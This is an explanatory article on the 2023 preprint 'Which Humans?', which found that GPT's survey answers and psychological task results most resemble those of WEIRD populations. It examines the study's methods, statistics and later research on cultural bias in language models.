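# "Which Humans?": the 2023 study by Atari, Henrich and colleagues of whose psychology GPT resembles

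## What did the study ask, and why did it draw attention?

*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), is a study of which human populations large language models resemble psychologically. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text; its developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. The five authors, at Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, gave GPT, OpenAI's family of LLMs, questions from an international values survey and two psychological tasks, and compared the results with data from people in dozens of countries. GPT most resembled people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. It resembled a country's people less the more culturally distant that country was from the United States, with a correlation of −.70 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

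By 2023, researchers and companies commonly described models as "human-level" or "human-like" in papers and technical reports without saying which people they meant. The title "Which Humans?" is a response to that omission. In its technical report on GPT-4, then its latest model, OpenAI described "human-level performance" on difficult professional and academic benchmarks. The economist John Horton argued that LLMs are implicit computational models of humans. He called such a model *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. A researcher gives it some information and preferences, places it in a situation and studies what it does.

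The question "which humans?" is a stronger objection to Horton's economic simulations than to OpenAI's exam comparisons, because a professional exam has an obvious comparison group, the people who take it, while the "humans" in a simulation could be anybody. If a model behaves like an American student, a simulation that uses it will at best predict how American students behave. This was already a practical concern in 2023, when some social scientists were proposing to replace human participants in psychological research with LLMs. It remains one because this research continues. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) credits Horton with formalizing the idea of LLMs as stand-ins for people and extends the work that grew from it.

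### The argument about WEIRD samples

Henrich had already made much the same complaint about psychology itself in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), written with Heine and Norenzayan. That paper used the label WEIRD for the societies that supply most subjects of behavioral research. It reported that 96% of subjects in the top journals of six subfields of psychology from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates in psychology courses.

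A narrow sample is not a problem if people everywhere are similar on the trait being studied, or if the sample falls near the middle of the human range. Henrich and his coauthors reviewed the comparative studies they could find and concluded that populations often differ considerably, with WEIRD people frequently at one end of the range. Even the strength of a visual illusion can vary between populations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

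The 2023 study uses two other differences from that review. When psychologists ask people to describe themselves in a series of short statements, Americans, Australians and Swedes are far more likely to list personality traits and attitudes, and less likely to name roles and relationships, than Malaysians, East Asians or the Maasai. People also differ in how they group things. Americans tend to pair a notebook with a magazine because both belong to the same category, while Chinese participants more often pair the notebook with a pencil because the two are used together. Psychologists call the American habit analytic thinking and the Chinese one holistic thinking.

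The review's evidence on cooperation matters most for Horton's proposal. In one set of experiments, students in many countries could pay to take money from other members of their group. In Zurich and several other Western places, students mostly punished people who contributed too little to the common pot. In about half of the samples, many students also paid to punish people who had contributed *more* than they had.

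The 2010 review is harder to apply here because its authors deliberately left out personal values, which researchers already expected to vary between societies. They wanted to challenge what psychologists took to be universal. Most of the 2023 study, however, concerns values and attitudes. Researchers already knew that countries differ on these, and the study adds where GPT falls among them.

### The World Values Survey

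To find that place, Atari and colleagues needed many populations' answers to the same questions, which the World Values Survey (WVS) provides. Ronald Inglehart, of the University of Michigan, started the survey in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. It has since covered more than 120 societies, in waves about five years apart, with questions on topics including family, religion, politics, trust, corruption, migration and gender. Atari and colleagues used the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, and had 94,278 respondents from 65 nations after cleaning the data.

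Each national team draws a sample that should represent all adults in private households. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people, but 1,000 is enough for countries with under two million inhabitants, and very large or diverse countries need at least 1,500. The team must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by 15% or more of the population. In most countries, an interviewer then asks the questions in person. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States used web, postal or telephone surveys instead. This may complicate the comparison with GPT, since people may type answers into a form that they would not give an interviewer in their home, and the countries that did not interview in person are mostly rich and Western.

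The study doesn't include India, the most populous country in the world, so it can't show how closely GPT matches people there. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the organizers added India's data in a final update in April 2024, seven months after the preprint came out.

### Cultural distance from the United States

For the other half of their main result, Atari and colleagues needed a measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. They took it from *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (2020), by Muthukrishna, Bell, Henrich and colleagues. The measure adapts the fixation index, or F<sub>ST</sub>, which population geneticists use to express how separate two populations are by comparing how often each gene variant occurs in them. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat a survey question as a location on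 the genome and each possible answer as a variant.

For a single question the calculation is short. Draw pairs of people at random from the two countries pooled together, and note how often the two give different answers (H<sub>T</sub>). Then draw both members of each pair from the same country and note how often they differ (H<sub>g</sub>). The distance is the gap between these two figures, as a share of the first:

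$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

For a yes-or-no question asked in two countries of equal size, the distance is 0 if half the people in each say yes, because pairs from the same country disagree exactly as often as pairs from the pool. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, pairs from the same country never disagree, and the distance is 1. If a third say yes in one country and two thirds in the other, pairs from the pool disagree half the time and pairs from the same country four times in nine, so the distance is one ninth, or about 0.11. The cultural distance between two countries is the average of these values over all the questions.

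This method compares whole distributions of answers, while older measures compared averages. On Geert Hofstede's scales, long a standard source for cultural comparisons, Brazil and Turkey have almost the same score for individualism (38 and 37). But Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks do, and Brazil's distance from the United States is 0.072, while Turkey's is 0.120.

The measure also misses differences in how strongly countries lean the same way. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged graded answers, so that "very important" and "rather important" count as the same. They did this because some populations choose the extreme options on a questionnaire more readily than others, and that habit could be mistaken for a difference in belief.

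The distances come from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves of the World Values Survey, which together had 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. The 2023 study compares these distances with how closely GPT's answers match those from a single later wave of the same survey.

Canada is culturally closest to the United States, at 0.026, followed by Australia (0.035), Singapore (0.038) and Great Britain (0.046). Japan is at 0.115, China at 0.150 and Egypt, the farthest, at 0.234. These numbers rank the countries and roughly show how large the differences are, but the scale is not linear, so Egypt is not nine times as far from the United States as Canada is.

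Cultural distance from the United States is also not quite the same as being un-WEIRD. Norway, at 0.124, is farther from the United States than India (0.093) or Zambia (0.083). Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that their American scale may serve as a proxy for a WEIRD scale, but warn that WEIRD countries can be far apart from one another. They describe the scale as a single line through a space of many dimensions, so although Norway and Japan are about equally far from the United States, that does not make them similar to each other. Atari and colleagues call the same numbers distances in "WEIRDness", which is a stronger claim than Muthukrishna and colleagues make.

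### The hypothesis and the three claims

Atari, Henrich and colleagues argue that GPT is likely to be WEIRD because WEIRD people wrote most of what it learned from. People elsewhere are less likely to be literate, to use the internet and to leave text where AI companies can easily collect it, and the technology relies far more on English than on any other language. Human feedback may add to the tilt. Companies use it to stop models from producing harmful content, but societies disagree about what is harmful or offensive, so it matters whose feedback a company collects. The authors note that this step could also make a model less like any human population, since real people say hateful things.

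Atari, Henrich and colleagues sum up the idea as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". This implies that larger models will not necessarily be less WEIRD, because they can learn from the same skewed text.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the study does not test it. GPT is the only model it examines, and a test would need to at least compare models trained on different text or with different feedback. "Which Humans?" describes training data as "most likely" the cause in its discussion, but only "possibly" the cause in its conclusion. Later researchers have run such comparisons, and not all of their results support the hypothesis.

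The study tests how GPT answers questions and makes three claims. First, GPT's answers to the WVS questions about values and attitudes most resemble those of WEIRD populations. Second, when asked which two of three things belong together, GPT groups them analytically, as WEIRD people tend to. The third claim is about how GPT describes other people. A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck had written that it was natural to ask how well GPT-4 understands humans. Atari and colleagues had GPT list ways in which an average person might describe themselves, and argue that the answers describe a WEIRD person, though most people in the world are not WEIRD. The correlation of −.70 comes only from the survey part of the study, but the paper's abstract wrongly attributes it to "cognitive psychological tasks".

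### Release and reception

Atari and colleagues released the paper in September 2023 on PsyArXiv, a server where psychologists post work ahead of journal review. On 23 September, Henrich wrote in a summary on Twitter that the more culturally distant a place is from the United States, the lower its correlation with GPT. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the tweet that month on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* He added little beyond the answer "Yes, in short". Cowen chose the word "triumph", whereas Atari and colleagues treat this pattern as a bias that developers should reduce.

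The trade press took an interest in the study's map of cultures, which plots GPT as if it were another country and places it in the Western group. Atari told IT Brief New Zealand that the map reduces many variables on morality, politics and well-being to two dimensions.

The paper became a standard citation among researchers for WEIRD bias in language models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) lists it first among four sources for the claim that models have this bias. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) cites it for the finding that LLMs cluster near WEIRD populations, which it calls one of the most consistent results in the literature. The 2026 paper reproduces that result but disputes the explanation from training data. Such citations often stretch the study a little by applying its findings about the GPT of 2023 to LLMs in general.

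Readers outside the field have also kept returning to the study. In December 2025, surprisetalk's post *Which Humans?* brought the preprint to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One reader asked whether newer models had become better or worse in this respect. Another thought WEIRD values in LLMs were mostly a good thing, arguing that today's written text happens to be liberal and respectful of human rights, unlike the views of most people who have ever lived. Someone replied that the same text also encodes Western hypocrisies and blind spots.

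No journal appears to have published the study. Henrich's website still listed it as a 2023 preprint in August 2026, and *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) cites it with a year but no journal. Atari now directs a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that studies, among other things, whether AI models capture the diversity of human moral values or flatten it. The selected publications on UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari* page do not include *Which Humans?* but include a 2026 article on moral stereotyping in LLMs, which he and three coauthors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

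## How closely did GPT's survey answers match those of each country?

Atari and colleagues asked GPT the WVS questions through OpenAI's API. They collected 1,000 answers to each question so that GPT's sample would be about as large as the national samples, which average about 1,450 people. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT with people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

It is less clear how they asked GPT the questions. "Which Humans?" calls the model only "GPT" and refers readers to a Methods section and Supplementary Materials, but the PDF on Harvard's website includes neither, and Henrich's page for the preprint shows no supplement. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a University of Sydney doctoral thesis that tabulates studies of this kind, lists the model as GPT-3.5. That is plausible, although GPT-4 had been out for six months when the preprint appeared. The wording of the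 prompt, the order of the answer options, the sampling settings and the list of discarded questions remain unknown.

These details can change the answers. In May 2022, Johnson twice asked LaMDA, a Google model, how important family was in its life, and both times it answered that family was very important. When she added "or not important" to the question, both answers ranked friends above family. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested WVS questions in three languages and found that the results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and on how the researcher samples its answers. These choices can make a model look more or less similar to people than it is when its answers are compared with average human answers.

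### GPT's nearest neighbors

WVS questions have different answer scales, so Atari and colleagues first normalized all the variables. They then treated GPT and each country as points in a space with 262 dimensions. They ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the closest points into groups, then keeps joining the closest groups until everything forms a single tree.

GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The match with Spanish-speaking Uruguay would be surprising if GPT's values simply came with the English language, though one country is not much evidence either way.

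Atari and colleagues mapped the same data in two dimensions, and this map drew the trade press's attention. They used multidimensional scaling, which keeps the distances between points as close as possible to the original ones. They then colored the countries by cluster, choosing the number of clusters by a statistical criterion. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, describes three clusters besides GPT's Western one: one of mostly Asian societies, one with many Latin American countries and one with many Muslim-majority and some African countries. He names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as the closest to GPT, whereas the preprint lists the United States and Uruguay as the closest.

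A two-dimensional map of 262 variables leaves out a lot, so Atari and colleagues checked it with a principal components analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first two components gave a picture very similar to the map, but they accounted for only 34.3% of the variance. GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth components.

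GPT differed from every population in the survey, but the WEIRD ones were still the closest to it. To see how this is possible, suppose all countries lie on a line three units long, with the WEIRD countries at one end, and GPT is four units directly above that end. By Pythagoras, GPT is five units from the other end. It is therefore farther from every country than any two countries are from each other, yet it is nearest to the WEIRD ones. A map that showed only the line would place GPT at the WEIRD end and hide the distance between them.

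Calling GPT WEIRD on this evidence means that it differs less from WEIRD people than from anyone else. How much it differs from them depends on what the third and fourth components measure, which Atari and colleagues left to the missing supplement. GPT may have stood out on those components because it had unusual views on, say, religion, which would be a finding about its values, or because it used the answer scales differently from people, which would be a finding about how models fill in questionnaires. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, mention other researchers who argue that models have their own response patterns, which match no human group.

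Atari and colleagues also repeated the scaling on six separate sets of questions: core questions, happiness, trust, economic values, political attitudes and postmaterialism (roughly, how much people prioritize self-expression over economic and physical security). The patterns were similar in each, and GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

### One similarity score per country

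The main test has two steps. In the first, Atari and colleagues gave each country a GPT-human similarity score, which is the correlation between GPT's answers and the country's average answers across all the variables. If *g* is GPT's average answer to question *i* and *h* is the country's, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2 \sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

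where the bars mark averages over all questions. The score is high if the questions on which GPT gives high answers are also the ones on which people in that country do.

Here is an invented example with four questions, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Correlation with GPT | Average gap from GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
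| Country A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | .92 | 0.10 |
| Country B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −.32 | 0.20 |
| Country C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | .92 | 0.15 |

Country A's score is 0.18 divided by the square root of 0.20 × 0.19, which is 0.92. People in country B give their highest answer where GPT gives its lowest, so country B's score is negative.

Country C is country A with 0.2 subtracted from every answer, and it gets the same score because a correlation ignores differences in level. This can be an advantage, since some populations choose higher numbers whatever the question is, and the correlation removes the effect of that habit. But if all four questions were about religion, C would be a much less religious country than A, and the score would not show it. Qi and colleagues used a measure that does register such differences. It calculates how much of one distribution of answers would have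 to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

The score's meaning also depends on how the authors scaled the questions. People in most countries say that family is very important. If GPT does too, this agreement alone raises its raw correlation with every country. Expressing each country's answer relative to the average of all countries would remove this shared agreement, so the score would measure whether GPT departs from the average in the same direction as that country. Atari and colleagues normalized the variables for the cluster analysis but do not specify whether they used the normalized values here.

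In the second step, the researchers correlated the similarity scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. The correlation, r = −.70, is the study's best-known number. Squaring it gives .49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variance in how closely GPT matches different countries.

The correlation of −.70 describes a trend across countries, not how high the scores are. It would be the same whether the scores ran from .1 to .4 or from .6 to .9, so a strong correlation is compatible with GPT being an outlier.

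### Does the result hold up, and is it about culture?

Atari and colleagues made three checks. The first was a rank correlation, which was −.72. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the countries, so a few extreme ones cannot produce this result. The result is also reassuring because the distance scale isn't linear, and a rank correlation doesn't need it to be.

The second check accounted for geography. Neighboring countries often share languages, religions and history, so the 49 countries are not independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −.82 to −.52 around −.70, which probably understates the uncertainty. Atari and colleagues fitted a multilevel model that allows for this grouping, and the relationship remained (B = −0.90, standard error 0.16). They do not give the units of B, but if it is in the original units, the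 model predicts a similarity score about .19 lower for Egypt than for Canada.

For the third check, they correlated the similarity scores with measures of development:

| Country measure | Correlation with GPT-human similarity | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States | −.70 | 49% |
| Human Development Index | .85 | 72% |
| GDP per capita (logarithm) | .85 | 72% |
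| Internet users as a share of population | .69 | 48% |

"Which Humans?" presents these numbers as support for its main result, since a model that resembles people in WEIRD societies should also resemble people in developed, rich and connected countries. But development and income correlate with GPT's similarity to a country at least as strongly as cultural distance does, and apparently more strongly. Rich countries also tend to be culturally closer to the United States, so wealth could explain some or all of the −.70 correlation with cultural distance.

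The 2023 data are compatible with GPT matching either American culture in particular or the values that people in rich countries tend to share. A regression that included both wealth and cultural distance would test whether distance still predicts similarity among equally rich countries, but Atari and colleagues do not report one. Qi and colleagues later compared the five parts of the WEIRD label in a single model and found that national income was the strongest predictor.

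### The overlap between the two measures

The two variables in the main correlation are not independent, because the similarity scores and the distances calculated by Muthukrishna and colleagues both come from the WVS, though from different waves. In most countries where people answered like Americans in 2010, they still did in 2020.

This means that the −.70 follows largely from GPT's closeness to the United States. Suppose that GPT's answers are a mixture of the American pattern and a second part that is unrelated to any country's answers. Then, for every country,

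$$\text{corr}(\text{GPT}, \text{country}) = k \times \text{corr}(\text{US}, \text{country})$$

where *k* is the correlation between GPT and the United States. Each country's similarity score is just its similarity to the United States, multiplied by the same constant. The correlation of these scores with cultural distance would be equally strong for a *k* of .3 and a *k* of .9.

The test could still have failed. If GPT had answered like Egyptians, the correlation would probably have been positive, and if it had answered at random, the correlation would have been near zero. The correlation of −.70 is therefore good evidence about GPT's position among the surveyed countries. But it adds less to the cluster analysis than it seems to, because both analyses use the same answers to place GPT near the United States.

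Running the same test on Americans would have provided a useful benchmark. This would mean correlating each country's answers with those of the American sample, then comparing these scores with cultural distance. The result would not be exactly −1, because the distance scale uses whole distributions and older data. GPT's −.70 would be nearly as strong as the method allows if the American result were −.75, but a result of −.95 would leave a clear gap to explain.

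Using the newest data for both measures would not solve the problem. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* uses a version of the distance scale with survey data up to the 2017 wave. With that version, the two measures would cover the same years but overlap even more. A more independent test relates the distances to something outside the survey. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* does this with people, using the cultural distance of international MBA students' home countries as a predictor.

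### A thousand answers from one model

Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers per question "in an attempt to capture variance". In a national survey, variance comes from differences between people. A model's variance comes from chance in how the software picks its words. The model gives each possible next word or number a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

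*T* is the temperature, and higher values make the choice more random. If two options' scores differ by 6, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 99.8% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 95% at a temperature of 2. Drawing 1,000 answers estimates these probabilities for one model and one prompt, so it is more like rolling the same loaded die 1,000 times than interviewing 1,000 people.

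Researchers can link each person's answers across the WVS to see, for instance, whether religious people are less accepting of abortion. They can't do this with GPT's answers if it answers each question separately.

Peter Park, a co-author of "Which Humans?", found in another study that a GPT model's answers can vary little when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. They could not analyze six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer to a key question nearly every time. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model responded to questions of taste, politics and morality as if each had a right answer. When asked to choose between $50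 and a kiss from a favorite movie star, the model chose the kiss in all 520 runs, while people in an earlier replication split 51 to 49.

Giving the model different identities did not necessarily help. Park and colleagues told it to answer as people with random combinations of age, race, religion and other traits, and asked whether it was permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model answered no in all 982 runs, while 17% of people in the replication had answered yes. Its answers did vary when the choice was to divert the trolley toward one person, which it called permissible in 36% of runs.

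Park and colleagues' most worrying result for survey research came from a question about political orientation. The model answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. Both times it had picked the last option on the list. A researcher who used only one order would have had a large sample and a tiny margin of error, but the answer would have been meaningless. Six of the nine "correct answers" they tested persisted when the options were reversed, so the problem affected only some questions.

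These results don't overturn the correlation of −.70. Its statistical significance depends on the 49 countries, not the 1,000 answers, so repeated sampling did not inflate it. Errors from option order would also usually weaken such a correlation, unless the last options happened to be the ones people in WEIRD countries prefer. But the results may help explain why GPT was an outlier. If a model nearly always picks the same option, its average lies almost exactly on that option, often at the end of the scale, while a country's average is rarely so close to a single option because its people disagree.

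Newer models still give less varied answers than people do. Qi and colleagues chose an older GPT-3.5 model partly because GPT-4 tended to put extreme probabilities on single answers. In 2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* tested models on WVS questions, giving them short descriptions of real respondents to imitate. Ten of the off-the-shelf models had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The standard deviation of their answers was between 58% and 87% of the human figure. For two other models, fine-tuned on WVS data, it was 50% and 62%. Raising their temperature from 0 to 1 increased these figures only to 51% and 65%.

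## Does GPT also group objects and picture people in a WEIRD way?

The survey results concern opinions, which people often write down. A model could learn American views on divorce or immigration from text without learning the habits of thought that also differ between cultures. Atari and colleagues therefore gave GPT two tasks that psychologists use to study these habits.

### The triad task

In the triad task, people see three things and choose the two that are most closely related. Atari and colleagues give the example of shampoo, hair and beard. Pairing hair with beard is the analytic choice, because they are the same kind of thing, and pairing hair with shampoo is the holistic one. Neither choice is a mistake, so a model can't get a WEIRD score just by being good at the task. A preprint, *A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates*, describes a closely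 related task as highly replicable and reliable at distinguishing American from Chinese samples.

Atari and colleagues reworded the task slightly for GPT and used 20 triads. They queried the model 1,100 times because early trials with ChatGPT suggested that some runs would not produce usable answers. For comparison, they compiled results from 31 human populations. People in 30 of these had taken the same test on yourmorals.org, where volunteers fill in psychological questionnaires. The exception was the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers interviewed individually using a similar version of the test.

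GPT's average score was closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. All four countries are WEIRD, so the result supports the claim that GPT groups things analytically. The United States, which was among GPT's nearest neighbors on the survey, is not one of the four. Atari and colleagues chart the scores but don't correlate them with cultural distance, so this task has no figure comparable to the −.70 correlation.

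The human data are also weaker than the survey data. Visitors to a psychology website choose to take part, and they probably differ from their compatriots in education and politics. A 2015 study by Thomas Talhelm and others, which Atari and colleagues cite, found that liberals think more analytically than conservatives. If the site attracts mostly liberals in one country and a more even mix in another, the ranking of countries will partly reflect that difference. I expect this to make GPT's exact position less certain rather than to move it from one end of the range to the other.

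GPT may also have made analytic choices because it treated the triads as a school exercise in picking the odd one out, where the correct answer usually comes from sorting by category. The GPT-3.5 model studied by Park and colleagues similarly answered questions of taste as if they had a correct answer.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, later gave a similar task to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, running it 100 times in each language with each model. The American model paired things by relationship more often than the Chinese one, with average scores of 8.10 and 6.04, which is the reverse of the difference between American and Chinese people. Hu and colleagues don't state the number of triads or the range of the score, and they tested no people alongside the models, so we can't tell from their result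 whether GPT-4o is holistic by human standards. But the result does count against the idea that a model simply thinks like the people in its home country.

The language of the prompt shifted the two models' scores in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The two models together averaged 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, and since every condition had the same number of runs, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. Its answers became more holistic in Chinese, as cultural psychologists would expect, while ERNIE's became less so. Hu and colleagues concluded that language made no difference because they compared only the averages, in which the two shifts nearly cancel.

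### Do models think differently in Chinese and English?

The prompts that Atari and colleagues quote are in English, so GPT's analytic score may partly describe how it answers in English. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested for an effect of language in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological measures in Chinese and English, with 100 runs per language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes their three tests of thinking style:

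- The models read about someone's behavior and rated how far personality or circumstances caused it. In Chinese, they gave more weight to circumstances.
- They judged arguments that were logically valid but had implausible conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. In Chinese, they were more likely to reject such arguments.
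- They estimated how likely things were to change, for instance whether two kindergarteners who fight might become lovers as adults. In Chinese, they gave higher probabilities.

All three differences match those that psychologists report between East Asians and Westerners. The models also gave more collectivist answers in Chinese than in English, and the language affected their practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that when the researchers asked for help choosing an insurance slogan, GPT leaned toward "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and toward a slogan about the family's future in Chinese.

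Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards usually refer to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Here, as with GPT's survey answers, the standard deviation reflects only how much one model's repeated answers vary, which can be very little. If a model averages 4.1 in Chinese and 4.0 in English on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* is 1.0, a large effect by the usual standards, even though the answers hardly differ.

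In October 2025, two linguists published a critical reply. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the original study used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, on 30 to 60 items per task and asked the models to justify each answer. Prompt language had almost no effect on average:

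| Task | Items per language | Overall effect of language (*d*) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation will improve | 60 | 0.045 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Causes of behavior | 30 | 0.021 | ERNIE, GPT, Qwen |
| Logical arguments | 30 | 0.000 | None |
| How relationships will develop | 30 | −0.004 | GPT, Kimi |

Positive values mean higher scores in Chinese. The largest effect was for Qwen on the task about the causes of behavior (*d* = 0.54). ERNIE and GPT scored slightly lower in Chinese on the same task.

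These results make it hard to claim that language changes the thinking style of models in general, but they are weaker evidence that Lu and colleagues were wrong about the two models they tested. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions or prompts, so Sun and Wang had to write their own, and some of the choices they made could have hidden an effect. They told models to answer the questions about behavior as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so even if they are right, the two languages should differ little on this task. Sun and Wang write that prompts without a role gave similar results, but the figures they report come from prompts with the role. They also appear to have pooled ratings of personal and situational causes, in which case a shift from one to the other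 would cancel out.

*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique. According to Sun and Wang, the journal replied that the critique did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize" the study's conclusions. Zhang and Lu didn't mention the critique in their comments to Dolan in January 2026, but they addressed two of its points. They said they don't believe AI has culture as humans do, and that readers should be careful about generalizing from two models. They still expected similar patterns to appear more broadly.

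### How GPT describes an average person

Psychologists have used the self-description task since the 1950s. Participants complete 10 or 20 sentences that begin with "I am...", and researchers count how many mention roles and relationships. WEIRD people mention these less often.

Atari and colleagues also asked GPT for ten ways an average person might identify themselves, each starting with "I am...", and repeated this 1,100 times. GPT's answers were mostly personal attributes, with few roles or kin relations. The researchers plotted this result beside the self-descriptions of several human populations and concluded that GPT portrays the average person as WEIRD.

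The comparison is weak because the people and GPT did different tasks. A woman who writes "I am a mother of three" is describing her own life, whereas GPT had to guess what an unspecified person might write. A trait like "hard-working" could apply to almost anyone, unlike a particular role or family tie. People in Kenya or Japan might also list more traits if they had to describe an average person instead of themselves. Atari and colleagues report no human answers to GPT's version of the question, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

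It also isn't clear which population GPT should have described. Atari and colleagues meant the average human, but someone asked in English could reasonably think of an average person in an English-speaking country. The study's coding is open to dispute too, because it treats "I am a football player" as a personal characteristic, although a football player belongs to a team.

GPT can produce less individualistic self-descriptions when the prompt names a country. Luo, Du and Qiu (2024), in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and write ten "I am..." statements. Both models wrote fewer social statements for countries that score as more individualistic on Hofstede's index (r = −.35 for GPT-3.5 and −.37 for GPT-4). When human raters coded GPT-4's statements, the correlation was −.52.

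This is closer to the human task, but Luo and colleagues compared GPT's statements with an index of individualism, not with what people in those countries write about themselves. Some of the statements were national stereotypes. GPT-4's Australian often had Vegemite sandwiches for breakfast, and its Swiss person was punctual and fond of cheese and chocolate. The correlations suggest that GPT's statements partly reflect which countries are more individualistic, but they don't show that the statements match how people there see themselves.

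### Having WEIRD values and misjudging other people's

A model's own answers are different from its estimates of other people's answers. An anthropologist from Boston with typically American values may still predict accurately how people in Lagos would fill in a questionnaire, while someone whose values are close to the world average may be bad at predicting anyone else's. The survey and the triads measured GPT's default answers. To test the claim about how GPT pictures people, researchers need to have a model estimate a particular population's answers and compare its estimates with that population's actual answers.

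Atari later ran such a test with Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa and Jesse Graham in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). In the human data, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The team asked several GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how an average person in each country would rate the same statements. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that they asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 estimates.

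To measure the overall error for a country, they treated its six values as coordinates and calculated the distance between the model's estimate and the human average:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here *m* is the model's estimate for a value and *h* is the average human answer. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people care about moral values overall in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

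The team also collected answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a theory of morality as cooperation and covering 63 countries, produced the same pattern. The researchers adjusted the main sample for age and sex, but it came from the internet, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people.

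Atari and his coauthors compare these errors to human stereotyping, in which people think too well of groups like their own and too poorly of others. But the models may simply make countries too similar. Suppose people in a Western country average 3.2 on a five-point scale, people in a non-Western country average 4.2, and a model guesses 3.7 for both. It overestimates the Western country and underestimates the other, which looks like a pro-Western bias even though the model favors neither. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how readily people choose high numbers on a questionnaire, which a model would have to predict as well.

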